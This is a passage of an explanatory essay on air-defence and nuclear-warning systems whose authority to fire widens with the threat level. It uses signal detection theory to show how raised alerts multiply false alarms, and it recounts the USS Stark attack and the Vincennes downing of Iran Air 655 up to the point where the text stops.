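# Automated systems whose authority grows with the threat level, and how false alarms escalate

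## Alert levels, rules of engagement and delegated authority

Threat-dependent authority lets a military system or its crew take more actions, or act on weaker evidence, as the danger rises. Armed forces use it in air defence, where a crew may have a few minutes to decide whether an aircraft or missile is hostile, and in nuclear warning, where national leaders may have little longer. They use it because an attack can arrive before a request for permission can travel up the chain of command and back. But sensors and crews make mistakes, and a crew with wide authority can launch a missile because of a mistake that nobody else has checked.

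Suppose a surface-to-air missile battery detects an aircraft that does not answer a radio request to identify itself. On a quiet day, the crew labels the track "unknown", reports it, compares its course with the published air routes and waits. The aircraft may turn out to be a transport with a broken transponder. Now suppose the same crew sees an identical radar return an hour into a missile raid. The launchers are ready, headquarters has cleared the battery to fire at anything it cannot show to be friendly, and the link to headquarters keeps dropping out. The crew's orders have changed, but so has what the crew expects to see, and these rules are hard to judge mostly because the effects of those two changes are hard to separate.

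### What the orders fix

A force's alert level, or posture, is its declared state of readiness, which sets what it may do and how fast. American air defence splits this into two settings, described in the U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020). An "alert state" covers manning, equipment configuration, radar emissions and the resources a unit needs to be ready to fire. An "air defence warning" is white when attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable, and red when it is imminent or under way. The area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole theatre, sets the baseline warning. Subordinate commanders may raise the warning for their own region or sector on their own authority, but they may not lower it below the baseline.

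Rules of engagement are orders that define when a force may use its weapons and who may approve their use. One of them, the weapons control status, has three values, which set how sure an air-defence crew must be before it fires.

| Weapons control status | What the crew may fire at | An aircraft nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (most restrictive) | Targets it must engage in self-defence, or that higher authority orders it to engage | No shot, unless it attacks or an order comes |
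| Tight (the normal status) | Targets that count as hostile under the current rules | No shot until it meets a criterion for "hostile" |
| Free (least restrictive) | Anything the crew has not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire |

Moving from weapons tight to weapons free reverses the burden of proof. The other boundaries are less sharp than the table suggests. The right of self-defence applies at every status, so a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack may fire even at weapons hold. The standard for weapons tight also varies, because it depends on a separate list of hostile criteria. The U.S. Army's examples of these criteria range from an aircraft beginning an attack to one failing to send a proper friendly code. A commander who adopts the second criterion brings weapons tight quite close to weapons free without changing the status.

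That code belongs to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a neutral aircraft may lack the equipment and a friendly one may have a faulty set. Investigating an unknown aircraft further takes time. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT student project on the American Patriot air-defence missile, says the crew can call up the track's flight history on the display or ask other sources, such as an airborne radar aircraft.

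Misclassification means assigning an object or signal to the wrong class, such as labeling an airliner a fighter. Commanders can set a different status for each type of target, so a battery may be tight for aircraft and free for ballistic missiles at the same time. This makes misclassification more dangerous, because an aircraft that the computer labels a missile also falls under the looser rule for missiles.

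A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that is (a missed attack). With a given sensor, a crew that requires less evidence before reporting an attack will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

### Four things that can change

"Higher alert" is a loose phrase. Four different things can change when the threat level goes up, and they need not change together.

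A higher alert level may expand the list of permitted actions, but much of the change is preparation: more people at their stations, more radars transmitting, and launchers ready. These preparations don't fire any weapons, but they shorten the time from decision to launch, and an opponent with the right receivers can detect the radars.

A higher alert level can also reduce the evidence required to act. The clearest example in air defence is weapons free. In nuclear warning, the equivalent is requiring fewer independent sensors to agree. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the United States and Russia as waiting for both satellites and radar in calm periods but acting on either one alone in a crisis. They based this on open sources and acknowledged that analysts dispute whether and when either country works this way.

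The person or machine that decides may also change. Delegation gives a decision to a lower commander or a machine, and predelegation does so in advance for stated conditions. When air attack is imminent, the U.S. Army allows commanders to pass the authority to fire down to the leaders of Avenger teams, small crews with a vehicle-mounted short-range launcher. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) states that the area air defence commander sets the conditions for delegated authority "based upon the threat level and the complexity of engagements". This is close to a definition of threat-dependent authority, though the Air Force labels the advisory non-authoritative. Even then, a commander adjusts the authority. The warning colour and the weapons control status are declared separately, so a red warning does not by itself give anyone more freedom to fire.

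Automated weapon systems have two basic modes. In semi-automatic mode a person must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the switch setting. Any account of an accident therefore has to establish separately who had the authority to fire and who actually weighed the evidence.

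Finally, the mode determines the default, which is what the system does if nobody answers. It fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. The same problem arises on a larger scale when communications fail. An American fire unit that loses all contact with headquarters begins what the U.S. Army calls autonomous operations. "Autonomous" here describes the unit's human commander, who takes full responsibility for firing under the last orders received. If those orders were weapons free, the unit may stay at weapons free after the danger has passed.

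The Pentagon chose the opposite default for uncrewed weapons. Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, since replaced, prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from engaging, after losing its communications link, any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. It seems sensible to restrict a machine that loses contact while giving a crew in the same position more discretion, but this assumes that the crew still has good enough information to use that discretion well.

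### The case for widening authority under threat

The strongest argument for automating missile defense is how little time an engagement allows. Bertuccelli put the flight time of the Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and that of the longer-range Al Hussein at six to seven. He estimated that the steps before a Patriot launch take 50 to 100 seconds: about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify the launch and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. In the worst case, an Al Samoud attack leaves 80 seconds for everything else, including the interceptor's flight, so there is hardly time for a telephone call. Even that assumes the radar detects the missile as soon as it takes off. Hawley, who is critical of careless automation, agrees that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take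 part in each step.

Rockets and small drones pose the same problem at shorter range, and the U.S. Army delegates those shots to the lowest level that the rules permit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine for countering air and missile threats, also justifies decentralised execution partly because no single commander can direct the detailed actions of many units at once. It recommends preplanned responses, above all against ballistic missiles, but tells forces to use every opportunity that time allows to resolve doubts about a track's identity before firing. Together, these instructions support delegation when a target leaves no time to ask higher command, but give much weaker support for delegating shots at aircraft, which often leave time to ask. American practice is broadly consistent with this, since Patriot crews normally need an order from above to engage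 an aircraft.

The time available to respond to a nuclear warning varies widely. Barrett and colleagues estimate that leaders would have up to half an hour to decide after an apparent launch of intercontinental missiles, in an optimistic case, and effectively no time if a submarine fired from close by.

A second argument for delegating authority is that communications may fail. An enemy who knows that a battery must ask permission to fire has good reason to attack the radio links first, which could leave the battery unable to fire. Nuclear strategists have a similar worry, that a first strike would destroy a state's means of retaliating or of ordering retaliation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a state fears losing its ability to strike back, the more attractive it will find risky kinds of automation. If they are right, the loosest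 rules will tend to appear where the danger is already greatest, so anyone who simply counts accidents under loose rules would overestimate how many the rules caused.

The third argument concerns the harm from a missed attack. Bertuccelli roughly estimated that thousands would die if a crew failed to stop a missile, and fewer than ten if the crew shot down a friendly aircraft. On those figures, even a small chance that the missile is real would justify firing. But the figures rest on assumptions that favor firing. The first assumes a warhead that can kill thousands, and the second assumes a military aircraft, although an airliner may carry hundreds of people. Neither accounts for how the other side might respond.

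How much authority an automated system should have also depends on what else is in the sky. Safeguard, an American antimissile system of the 1970s, needed a single human authorization, after which its computer controlled most of the engagement. Hawley considers that reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of other traffic, where a wrong classification is much more likely.

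American policy on autonomous weapons reflects a version of the time-pressure argument. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive of January 2023 exempts certain defensive systems from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The exemption covers weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations while an operator supervises. This policy may be changing. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defence 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, to keep up with advances in AI. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about the risk to American and allied personnel. He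 asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

### Escalation, war and three claims to test

Inadvertent escalation and inadvertent war can both follow a mistake, and the terms are easy to confuse. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes an action it means as limited or defensive, without knowing that the action crosses the other side's line. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish this from accidental escalation, in which the state never intended the act at all, for instance because equipment malfunctioned or a unit got out of control. Inadvertent war begins when a side wrongly believes it is already under attack and launches what its leaders take to be a counterattack. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, defines inadvertent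 war slightly more broadly, to include conflicts that start when a country misreads an exercise, the weather or a malfunction as a provocation.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when an actor misjudges how the opponent will interpret an action, while inadvertent war occurs when an actor is wrong about what the opponent has already done. One can lead to the other. A crew that destroys an aircraft in what it believes is self-defence may escalate a crisis inadvertently. If the opponent then mistakes the shot for the start of a general attack and strikes back in full, the result is inadvertent war.

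Whether tying authority to the threat level turns classification errors into escalation depends on three claims:

- High alert produces more misclassification.
- Wider authority lets more misclassifications become actions.
- Those actions provoke the other side.

Any of these could be true without the others. A tense crew might mislabel more tracks but fire at none of them because headquarters checks each one. A mistaken shot might kill people without provoking retaliation.

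It is hard to tell whether a higher alert level itself causes misclassification, because commanders usually raise the alert when danger has risen, and danger also causes errors through such things as crowded screens, jamming, fatigue and a reasonable expectation of attack. Separating these effects requires comparing similar dangers under different rules, and there are few clean historical examples. Judging the effect of wider authority also requires estimating whether a crew with less authority would have stopped, and whether whoever it asked would have known any better. Consulting a headquarters that sees the same wrong label on the same data link causes delay and adds little judgement.

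Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and they report that accidents have often raised tension between states without leading to escalation. That is some evidence against the third claim, about provocation, but there have been few accidents in the middle of a severe crisis between nuclear powers. Models cannot easily make up for the shortage of cases. Barrett and colleagues treat the chance of a crisis as an outside input, unaffected by what either side does during one. Their model can therefore estimate how much a lower standard of evidence would add to the risk of a mistaken launch, but it cannot test whether one side's mistake makes the other side more dangerous.

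## Why a higher threat estimate produces more false alarms

A crew that expects an attack will label more harmless aircraft hostile, even if its radar and eyesight are as good as usual. Signal detection theory, much of which radar engineers worked out, explains why. Psychologists later applied it to people looking for something faint or rare, such as a tumour on an X-ray or a weapon in a suitcase. The theory treats separately how well an observer can distinguish two classes of object and how much evidence the observer demands before choosing one. A rise in the threat level can change either.

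### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a crew, or its computer, combines everything it knows about a radar track into a single score. The score rises if the aircraft is fast, heads for the battery or fails to answer the IFF query. Harmless aircraft mostly score low and hostile ones high, but an airliner with a dead transponder may score high and a careful attacker low. A plot of many such scores shows two overlapping bell curves, one for each group. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("dee-prime"). A large d′ means the evidence separates the two groups well.

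The crew also needs a decision threshold, a score above which it treats a track as hostile. Any threshold produces four outcomes: hostile objects detected, hostile objects missed, harmless objects passed over, and false alarms. If d′ is 3 and the threshold sits halfway between the peaks, the crew misses 6.7% of hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 6.7% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The crew needs a larger d′ to reduce both, which might come from a better sensor, a longer look or a working IFF set.

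### Where the threshold should go

The best threshold depends on how common hostile objects are and on how much each error costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, write the expected value of a threshold as the sum of the four outcomes, each weighted by its probability and its worth. The threshold that maximises this sum can be stated as a likelihood ratio, which is the number of times more likely a given score is if the object is hostile than if it is harmless. The crew should treat the object as hostile when the likelihood ratio exceeds

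((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

where p is the share of hostile objects among everything the crew examines. "Cost" here means how much worse the mistake is than the correct decision about the same object. There is also a way to see the result on the plot. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animals choosing for rewards, describes the best threshold as the point where the two curves cross, once each has been scaled by how common its class is and how much a correct answer pays. Making hostile objects more common raises the hostile curve, and the crossing point slides toward the harmless side.

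The crew never observes p directly and can only estimate it, and an alert is largely an instruction to raise that estimate.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose d′ = 3, a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the crew chooses the best threshold given what it believes.

| Believed share of hostile objects | Likelihood ratio required | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
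|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.12% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 7.1% | 94% |

On the quiet day, the crew waits for evidence about 100 times more typical of an attacker than of a harmless aircraft. On the tense day, the required ratio falls below one, so the crew should treat a track as hostile even if it looks slightly more like a harmless aircraft. The false-alarm rate is about 59 times higher on the tense day, even though the crew reads the screen just as well.

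If one object in ten really is hostile, the crew is right to lower its threshold. Among 1,000 objects, 100 are attackers. The quiet-day threshold would catch 49 of them with about one false alarm, while the lower threshold catches 94 with 64 false alarms. Missing 45 fewer attackers is worth 63 more false alarms when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Even with the added false alarms, about 59% of the objects the crew judges hostile are in fact hostile, up from 29% on the quiet day.

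If the warning was wrong and the true share is still 1 in 1,000, the crew raises about 71 false alarms per 1,000 objects instead of one. Its chance of catching the single attacker rises from 49% to 94%. Only about 1.3% of the objects it judges hostile are hostile, but it expects 59%. The crew has no easy way to discover the error, because each of those objects has passed a test that the crew believes is correct.

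Better evidence greatly reduces false alarms. With d′ = 5, the best threshold for p = 0.1 produces a false-alarm rate of only about 0.7% and detects more than 99% of attackers. Jamming and crowded skies make the curves overlap more. If d′ fell to 2 on the tense day, the false-alarm rate would rise from 7.1% to 17% because of poorer evidence alone, and a more accurate threat estimate would not remove that increase.

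The relative harm of the two errors also affects the false-alarm rate. Bertuccelli's rough death tolls imply that a missed missile kills at least 100 times as many people as a mistaken Patriot shot. In the same example, that ratio raises the quiet-day false-alarm rate from 0.12% to about 1.2%. If the object might instead be a full airliner and the two errors are equally harmful, the best tense-day threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1.3% and a detection rate of 78%. Bertuccelli doubted that signal detection theory fully describes Patriot crews, since they seemed neither to change their thresholds nor to lose trust in the system when false targets appeared on their displays. He suggested that the crews may not have regarded the loss of an aircrew as comparable to the loss of thousands of civilians. If so, their behaviour fits the theory fairly well. Or they may just not have adjusted their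 thresholds. Lynn and colleagues point to several experiments in which people adapted their thresholds poorly to stated payoffs.

A machine that classifies tracks faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Its threshold stays put until a person or a rule changes it, so stress doesn't affect it, but the threshold can still be badly chosen. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* explains that a designer of automated alarms who wants few misses when real events are rare has to accept a great many false alarms, and that operators may then start to ignore the alarms altogether. A machine fixed at a setting meant for tense days would keep raising false alarms all year, which is a reason to let the threshold vary with the danger, provided that somebody can estimate the danger.

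### From a false alarm to a shot

A false alarm harms nobody until someone acts on it. The expected number of wrongful shots is

harmless objects examined × false-alarm rate × share of false alarms that become shots

Authority enters through the last term. A crew that must ask permission may fire on a small share of its false alarms, because headquarters recognises some tracks and the delay clears up others. A crew with wide authority may fire on most of them. Continuing the illustration, suppose that the share is 10% under narrow authority and 90% under wide authority. Per 1,000 harmless objects, the crew would fire this many wrongful shots:

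| | Narrow authority (10%) | Wide authority (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet-day threshold | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Tense-day threshold | 7.1 | 64 |

The lower threshold multiplies wrongful shots by about 59, and the wider authority multiplies them by nine. Together they raise the number more than 500-fold. Lowering the threshold alone would have added about seven wrongful shots, and widening authority alone would have added about one. The other 56 or so of the 64 happen only because both changed at once, so undoing either change would prevent most of the wrongful shots. Returning the share to 10% would avoid 57 of them, even if the crew's threat estimate stayed high.

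Separating the number of false alarms from the share that become shots helps divide the blame between the rule and the danger, but only roughly. The threshold for an alarm may fall because the crew expects an attack, which is an effect of the danger, or because an order such as weapons free tells it to accept weaker evidence. The share of false alarms that become shots can also rise without any change in the orders, because a headquarters that shares the crew's fear will approve more of its requests.

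The 10% and 90% are also too simple. When a crew lowers its threshold, the extra false alarms are doubtful cases that it would previously have let pass. A headquarters that had its own sensors and kept its threshold higher would reject many of them, so assuming a constant 10% could understate the value of a check on a tense day.

### Counting the same signal twice

The formula requires the threat estimate to come from somewhere other than the signal the crew is judging. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 999 and a sensor then gives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 100. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. In the earlier example, that probability would only just justify treating the object as hostile.

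Suppose the same signal has led a commander to raise the alert level, and the crew treats the higher level as a second, equally strong piece of evidence. The crew multiplies the odds by 100 again and gets 10,000 to 999, a probability of 91%. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid when two reports can be wrong independently of each other, but here the second report only repeats the first and adds no new information. The mistake also lets weaker signals through. On the quiet day the crew needed a ratio of about 100, but if it counts every signal twice, a ratio of 10 is enough, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.12% to about 1.2%.

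Raising the alert because of one signal can still be sensible, since the extra sensors may show whether the threat is real. But if commanders pass down the alert level without the reasons for it, a crew told "red" cannot tell whether the alert is based on an intercepted order to attack or on the blip already on its screen. In practice, the evidence behind the alert usually overlaps partly with the crew's own, so the correct probability would lie between the two figures.

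For nuclear warning, the supplement to Barrett and colleagues' model of inadvertent nuclear war compares a high intelligence estimate of the chance of attack to the starting probability in this kind of calculation. It also quotes an account in which American warning staff instead counted such intelligence as if it were a sensor. Intelligence from separate sources justifies a higher starting probability, but if the analysts were reacting to the sensor, raising the probability counts the same evidence twice.

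Lowering the threshold is therefore right when the threat estimate is accurate and independent of the signal the crew is assessing. It does harm when the estimate is too high or based on the same data as the signal. A rule that ties the threshold to the alert level cannot distinguish these cases, because the alert level records that someone was concerned but not whether the estimate was accurate or what data it came from.

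### What people do when they expect more threats

The formula describes an ideal observer. Experiments on real observers mostly confirm the direction of the shift, but its size is another matter.

The largest body of evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a baggage scan. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30% of trials contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), while their ability to tell targets from distractors did not change reliably. Shifts were larger when the two target rates were further apart, and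 did not differ significantly between novices and professional screeners or radiologists.

The figure of 1.8 is probably too high for a crew on watch. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also much larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, whereas air-defence crews may never learn what an unidentified track was. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks even shift the opposite way, and as examples of a category become rarer, they start to include things they would earlier have left out. If that happens on a long quiet watch, crews may begin to see threats in ordinary traffic, and the contrast between quiet and tense days will be smaller than the theory predicts. Caruso and colleagues also had few studies with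 target rates below 1%, where most real warning systems operate.

Shooting tasks are closer to the decision a crew faces. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) tested 102 students and 51 police officers with pictures of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a phone. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". On half the trials, a message first told them that the suspect was armed, which they knew was usually but not always correct. The men were armed in 75% of trials with the message and 25% of trials without it. The message raised the error rate on unarmed men from 14.7% to 20.2% and lowered it on armed men from 22.0% to 15.9%. Officers had a lower overall error rate than students (15.1% against 21.2%).

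These averages give a rough d′ of about 1.8 both with and without the message, so the warning moved the threshold and left discrimination almost unchanged, as the theory describes. If both errors were equally bad, the best thresholds for those odds would have produced errors on about 6.5% of unarmed men without the message and 38% with it. People shifted their threshold only about a fifth as far as that. Other researchers have also found that people shift their thresholds too little, which suggests that the jump from 0.12% to 7.1% in the worked example overstates what a human crew would do. Software that applied the formula exactly would make the whole jump, which would be an advantage if the threat estimate were right and a serious danger if it were wrong.

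Johnson and colleagues also suggest that a warning could either incline a person toward shooting before they see anything or change how they perceive the object, so that reaching for a wallet seems more threatening. The second effect would be worse because looking longer might not correct the error. Something like this second effect may have occurred aboard USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

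*Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* reports a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. When it was unclear whether the subject was armed, erroneous information from the dispatcher significantly increased shooting errors. The officers had no more authority to shoot than usual, so the extra errors came from what the dispatcher had led them to expect.

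A machine can also create this expectation. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers searched a virtual environment for human targets, using an aid that highlighted some of them. The aid was biased towards highlighting enemies, biased towards highlighting friends, or neutral. It helped soldiers find targets, especially at night, but its bias shifted their threshold for calling a highlighted figure hostile. A person who approves each shot in semi-automatic mode may therefore add less independent judgement than the arrangement implies.

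Some experiments do not find more false alarms when targets are common. In the four experiments of *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed rare targets more often, but the target rate made no difference to false alarms. Sessions averaged only about one to six false alarms, which may have hidden a small effect. Uncertainty can also make people more careful. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, had people play an infantry soldier who should shoot only enemies, and varied how reliably uniforms, equipment and behaviour marked each side. The players lowered their thresholds for shooting slightly when enemies became harder to recognise, but raised them by much more when friends did. Their ability to tell friends from enemies did not change in either case. A crew that knows its own aircraft are hard to identify may hold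 back, even in a war.

Fear might lower the threshold without changing the expected number of attackers, but the evidence conflicts. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants had to shoot an opponent who drew a gun and hold fire if he drew a phone. The threat of an electric shock made them quicker and more accurate when the opponent had a gun. In the second of the paper's two studies, but not the first, it also made them shoot more often when he had a phone. The military personnel in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* responded sooner and with less confidence under threat of shock, but were no worse at telling friend from foe. Unclear images did make them more likely to shoot, so they hit more enemies and more friends. A mild shock is much less threatening than an incoming missile,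 so we can't infer much from either result about how large the effect would be in combat.

People's expectations may stay high after the threat level falls. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students search a simulated burning building and remove explosive cylinders, but not similar harmless ones, before rescuing a trapped person. Half of them trained with an average of six explosive cylinders per trial and half with two. The experimenters then told everyone, accurately, whether to expect more, fewer or about the same number. Students who had trained with six and were told to expect far fewer still removed more harmless cylinders than students who had an average of two throughout. The students found an alarm and the threat of an explosion stressful, but these did not change the pattern.

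Each group had only 12 students, and they lost little more than time by removing a harmless cylinder, so they had less reason to avoid false alarms than a crew that could launch a missile by mistake. Still, if soldiers behave at all similarly, an order returning a battery from weapons free to weapons tight would narrow its authority at once, but the crew might keep seeing attackers at the rate it had learned during the raid.

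## USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Less than fourteen months earlier, another American crew in the Persian Gulf had failed to treat an attacking aircraft as a threat, and Vincennes's rules were partly a response to that failure.

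### The missed attack on USS Stark

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and by 1987 both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. On the evening of 17 May that year, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) reports that 37 sailors died and 21 were wounded. Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship inside a declared war zone (Los Angeles Times, 1987), but American officials said the frigate was at least 10 miles outside the zone.

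Stark's crew had the Mirage on radar for eleven minutes before the first missile hit, but the ship never fired a weapon. According to a 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, six minutes before the hit a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. Two minutes later the jet turned toward the ship, and nobody in the control room noticed. Iraqi jets had flown about 330 such missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's official inquiry, in the copy released by the U.S. Navy (2018), found that the watch had been preparing to collect data for a routine report on the aircraft.

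Sharp found that the existing rules let the Stark's crew defend the ship "without absorbing the first hit". Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The Coontz's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear and put a missile on the launcher. Both crews were on the same mission in the same waters, so they probably responded differently because they had different expectations of what the aircraft would do.

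### What changed in the rules

Four days after the attack, The Press reported in *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) that Admiral Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, said they were on heightened alert but the rules of engagement had not changed. The rules were later revised. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the revised rules "clarified" commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that they "do not have to be shot at before responding". His review is included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led it. In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs warned pilots that an aircraft might be at risk if it ignored American ships' requests for identification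 or flew in a threatening way.

The rules of engagement may have been clarified, rather than changed, after the attack on Stark. The force's standing order to captains included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Another passage in the same annex dates from September 1986, so this sentence may predate the attack. The rules in force in July 1988 still required a crew to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

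The next change came after 18 April 1988, when American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in retaliation for a mine that had damaged an American frigate, and sank or crippled three Iranian vessels in the fighting that followed. Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, says in *The Fog of War* (2018) that President Reagan then let American ships fire on Iranian warships caught attacking neutral merchant vessels. Before that, they could fire only in self-defence. The new authority did not cover aircraft.

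For aircraft, the more important instruction was an air-defence order dated May 1988, which required crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was therefore assumed to be an enemy until somebody found evidence to the contrary.

Captains also had a personal reason not to wait. The Navy reprimanded Stark's captain and weapons officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The Fogarty report lists the Stark attack among the main grounds for Vincennes's decision to fire.

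### From radar echo to launch

Aegis, the combat system aboard Vincennes, links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Once the radar detects an object, the computers give it a track number and share that number over a data link, so that several ships can use it for the same aircraft. Aegis also sends IFF (identification, friend or foe) queries, and on Vincennes it sent them to air tracks once a minute. A crew member then assigns an identity, such as "friend" or "assumed enemy". Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to recognise an aircraft's type, which was left to human judgement.

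The crew can hand some of these steps to the computer by entering conditions in advance, known as doctrine. One condition active on Vincennes changed an unknown track to "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. For firing doctrine, the crew enters limits on factors such as range, speed, course and identity. Once the captain activates the doctrine in automatic mode, Aegis fires at any track within those limits.

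The recorded button presses suggest that Vincennes was operating semi-automatically, though the published report blacks out part of the ship's doctrine. The captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. An officer had to select the weapon, Rogers had to turn a firing key, and a console operator had to authorise the launch. The ship's one working close-in gun was in automatic mode, but a "hold fire" command was on.

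### 3 July 1988

Early that morning, gunboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guards were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At about 06:15 (Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Bandar Abbas), one of them fired on a helicopter from Vincennes. Cox says it fired ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning. Rogers took Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery toward the boats at high speed, and both ships crossed into Iranian waters. At 06:39 he asked permission to fire. His superiors first had him confirm that the boats were not leaving, and he replied that they were closing in. At 06:41 a task force commander gave permission without knowing, according to Cox, where the ships were. The ships opened fire at 06:43.

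Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Vincennes's radar detected it at 47 nautical miles. As it crossed the coast, a sailor labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as the May order required. Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, an IFF mode that civilian and military aircraft both use. A crew member looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. Cox attributes this partly to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

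Vincennes's computers assigned the aircraft track number 4474. A minute later the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Vincennes's computers correctly matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474.

Vincennes sent its first warning on a military distress frequency at 06:49 and began sending warnings on the civilian one at 06:50. The warnings identified the aircraft by course, speed or position. The Fogarty report judged such warnings ambiguous because a pilot could not be sure which aircraft they were meant for. It also concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control. The ship's only radio for civilian frequencies was tuned to the distress channel, and resetting it could take an hour.

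At about 06:50 the sailor who supervised identification saw a military (Mode II) reply on a separate IFF console. The crew knew that Iranian F-14s had used its code, 1100, so he announced a possible F-14. That console picks up replies from a distance that the operator sets by hand, and it does not follow a moving track. He had apparently left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only code 6760 from the airliner. But the stray reading seemed to have independent support, because another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen and several people believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14. A sailor on duty in that room denied reporting one.

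At 06:51 the crew of Vincennes told the task force commander that an F-14 was 28 miles away and that Rogers would fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. The commander agreed but ordered a warning first. His data link was down, so he could not check the report. In the control room, an officer called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. One of the ship's two main guns had just jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

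The airliner passed the 20-mile mark at 06:52, climbing through 10,000 feet. Rogers did not fire, because his crew had detected none of the radar emissions expected from a fighter.

The altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports on the air picture over the ship's internal circuit, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported him, though Crowe doubted they had reached this view independently. The radar recorded the aircraft climbing, from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,000 at 14 and 12,370 at 12.

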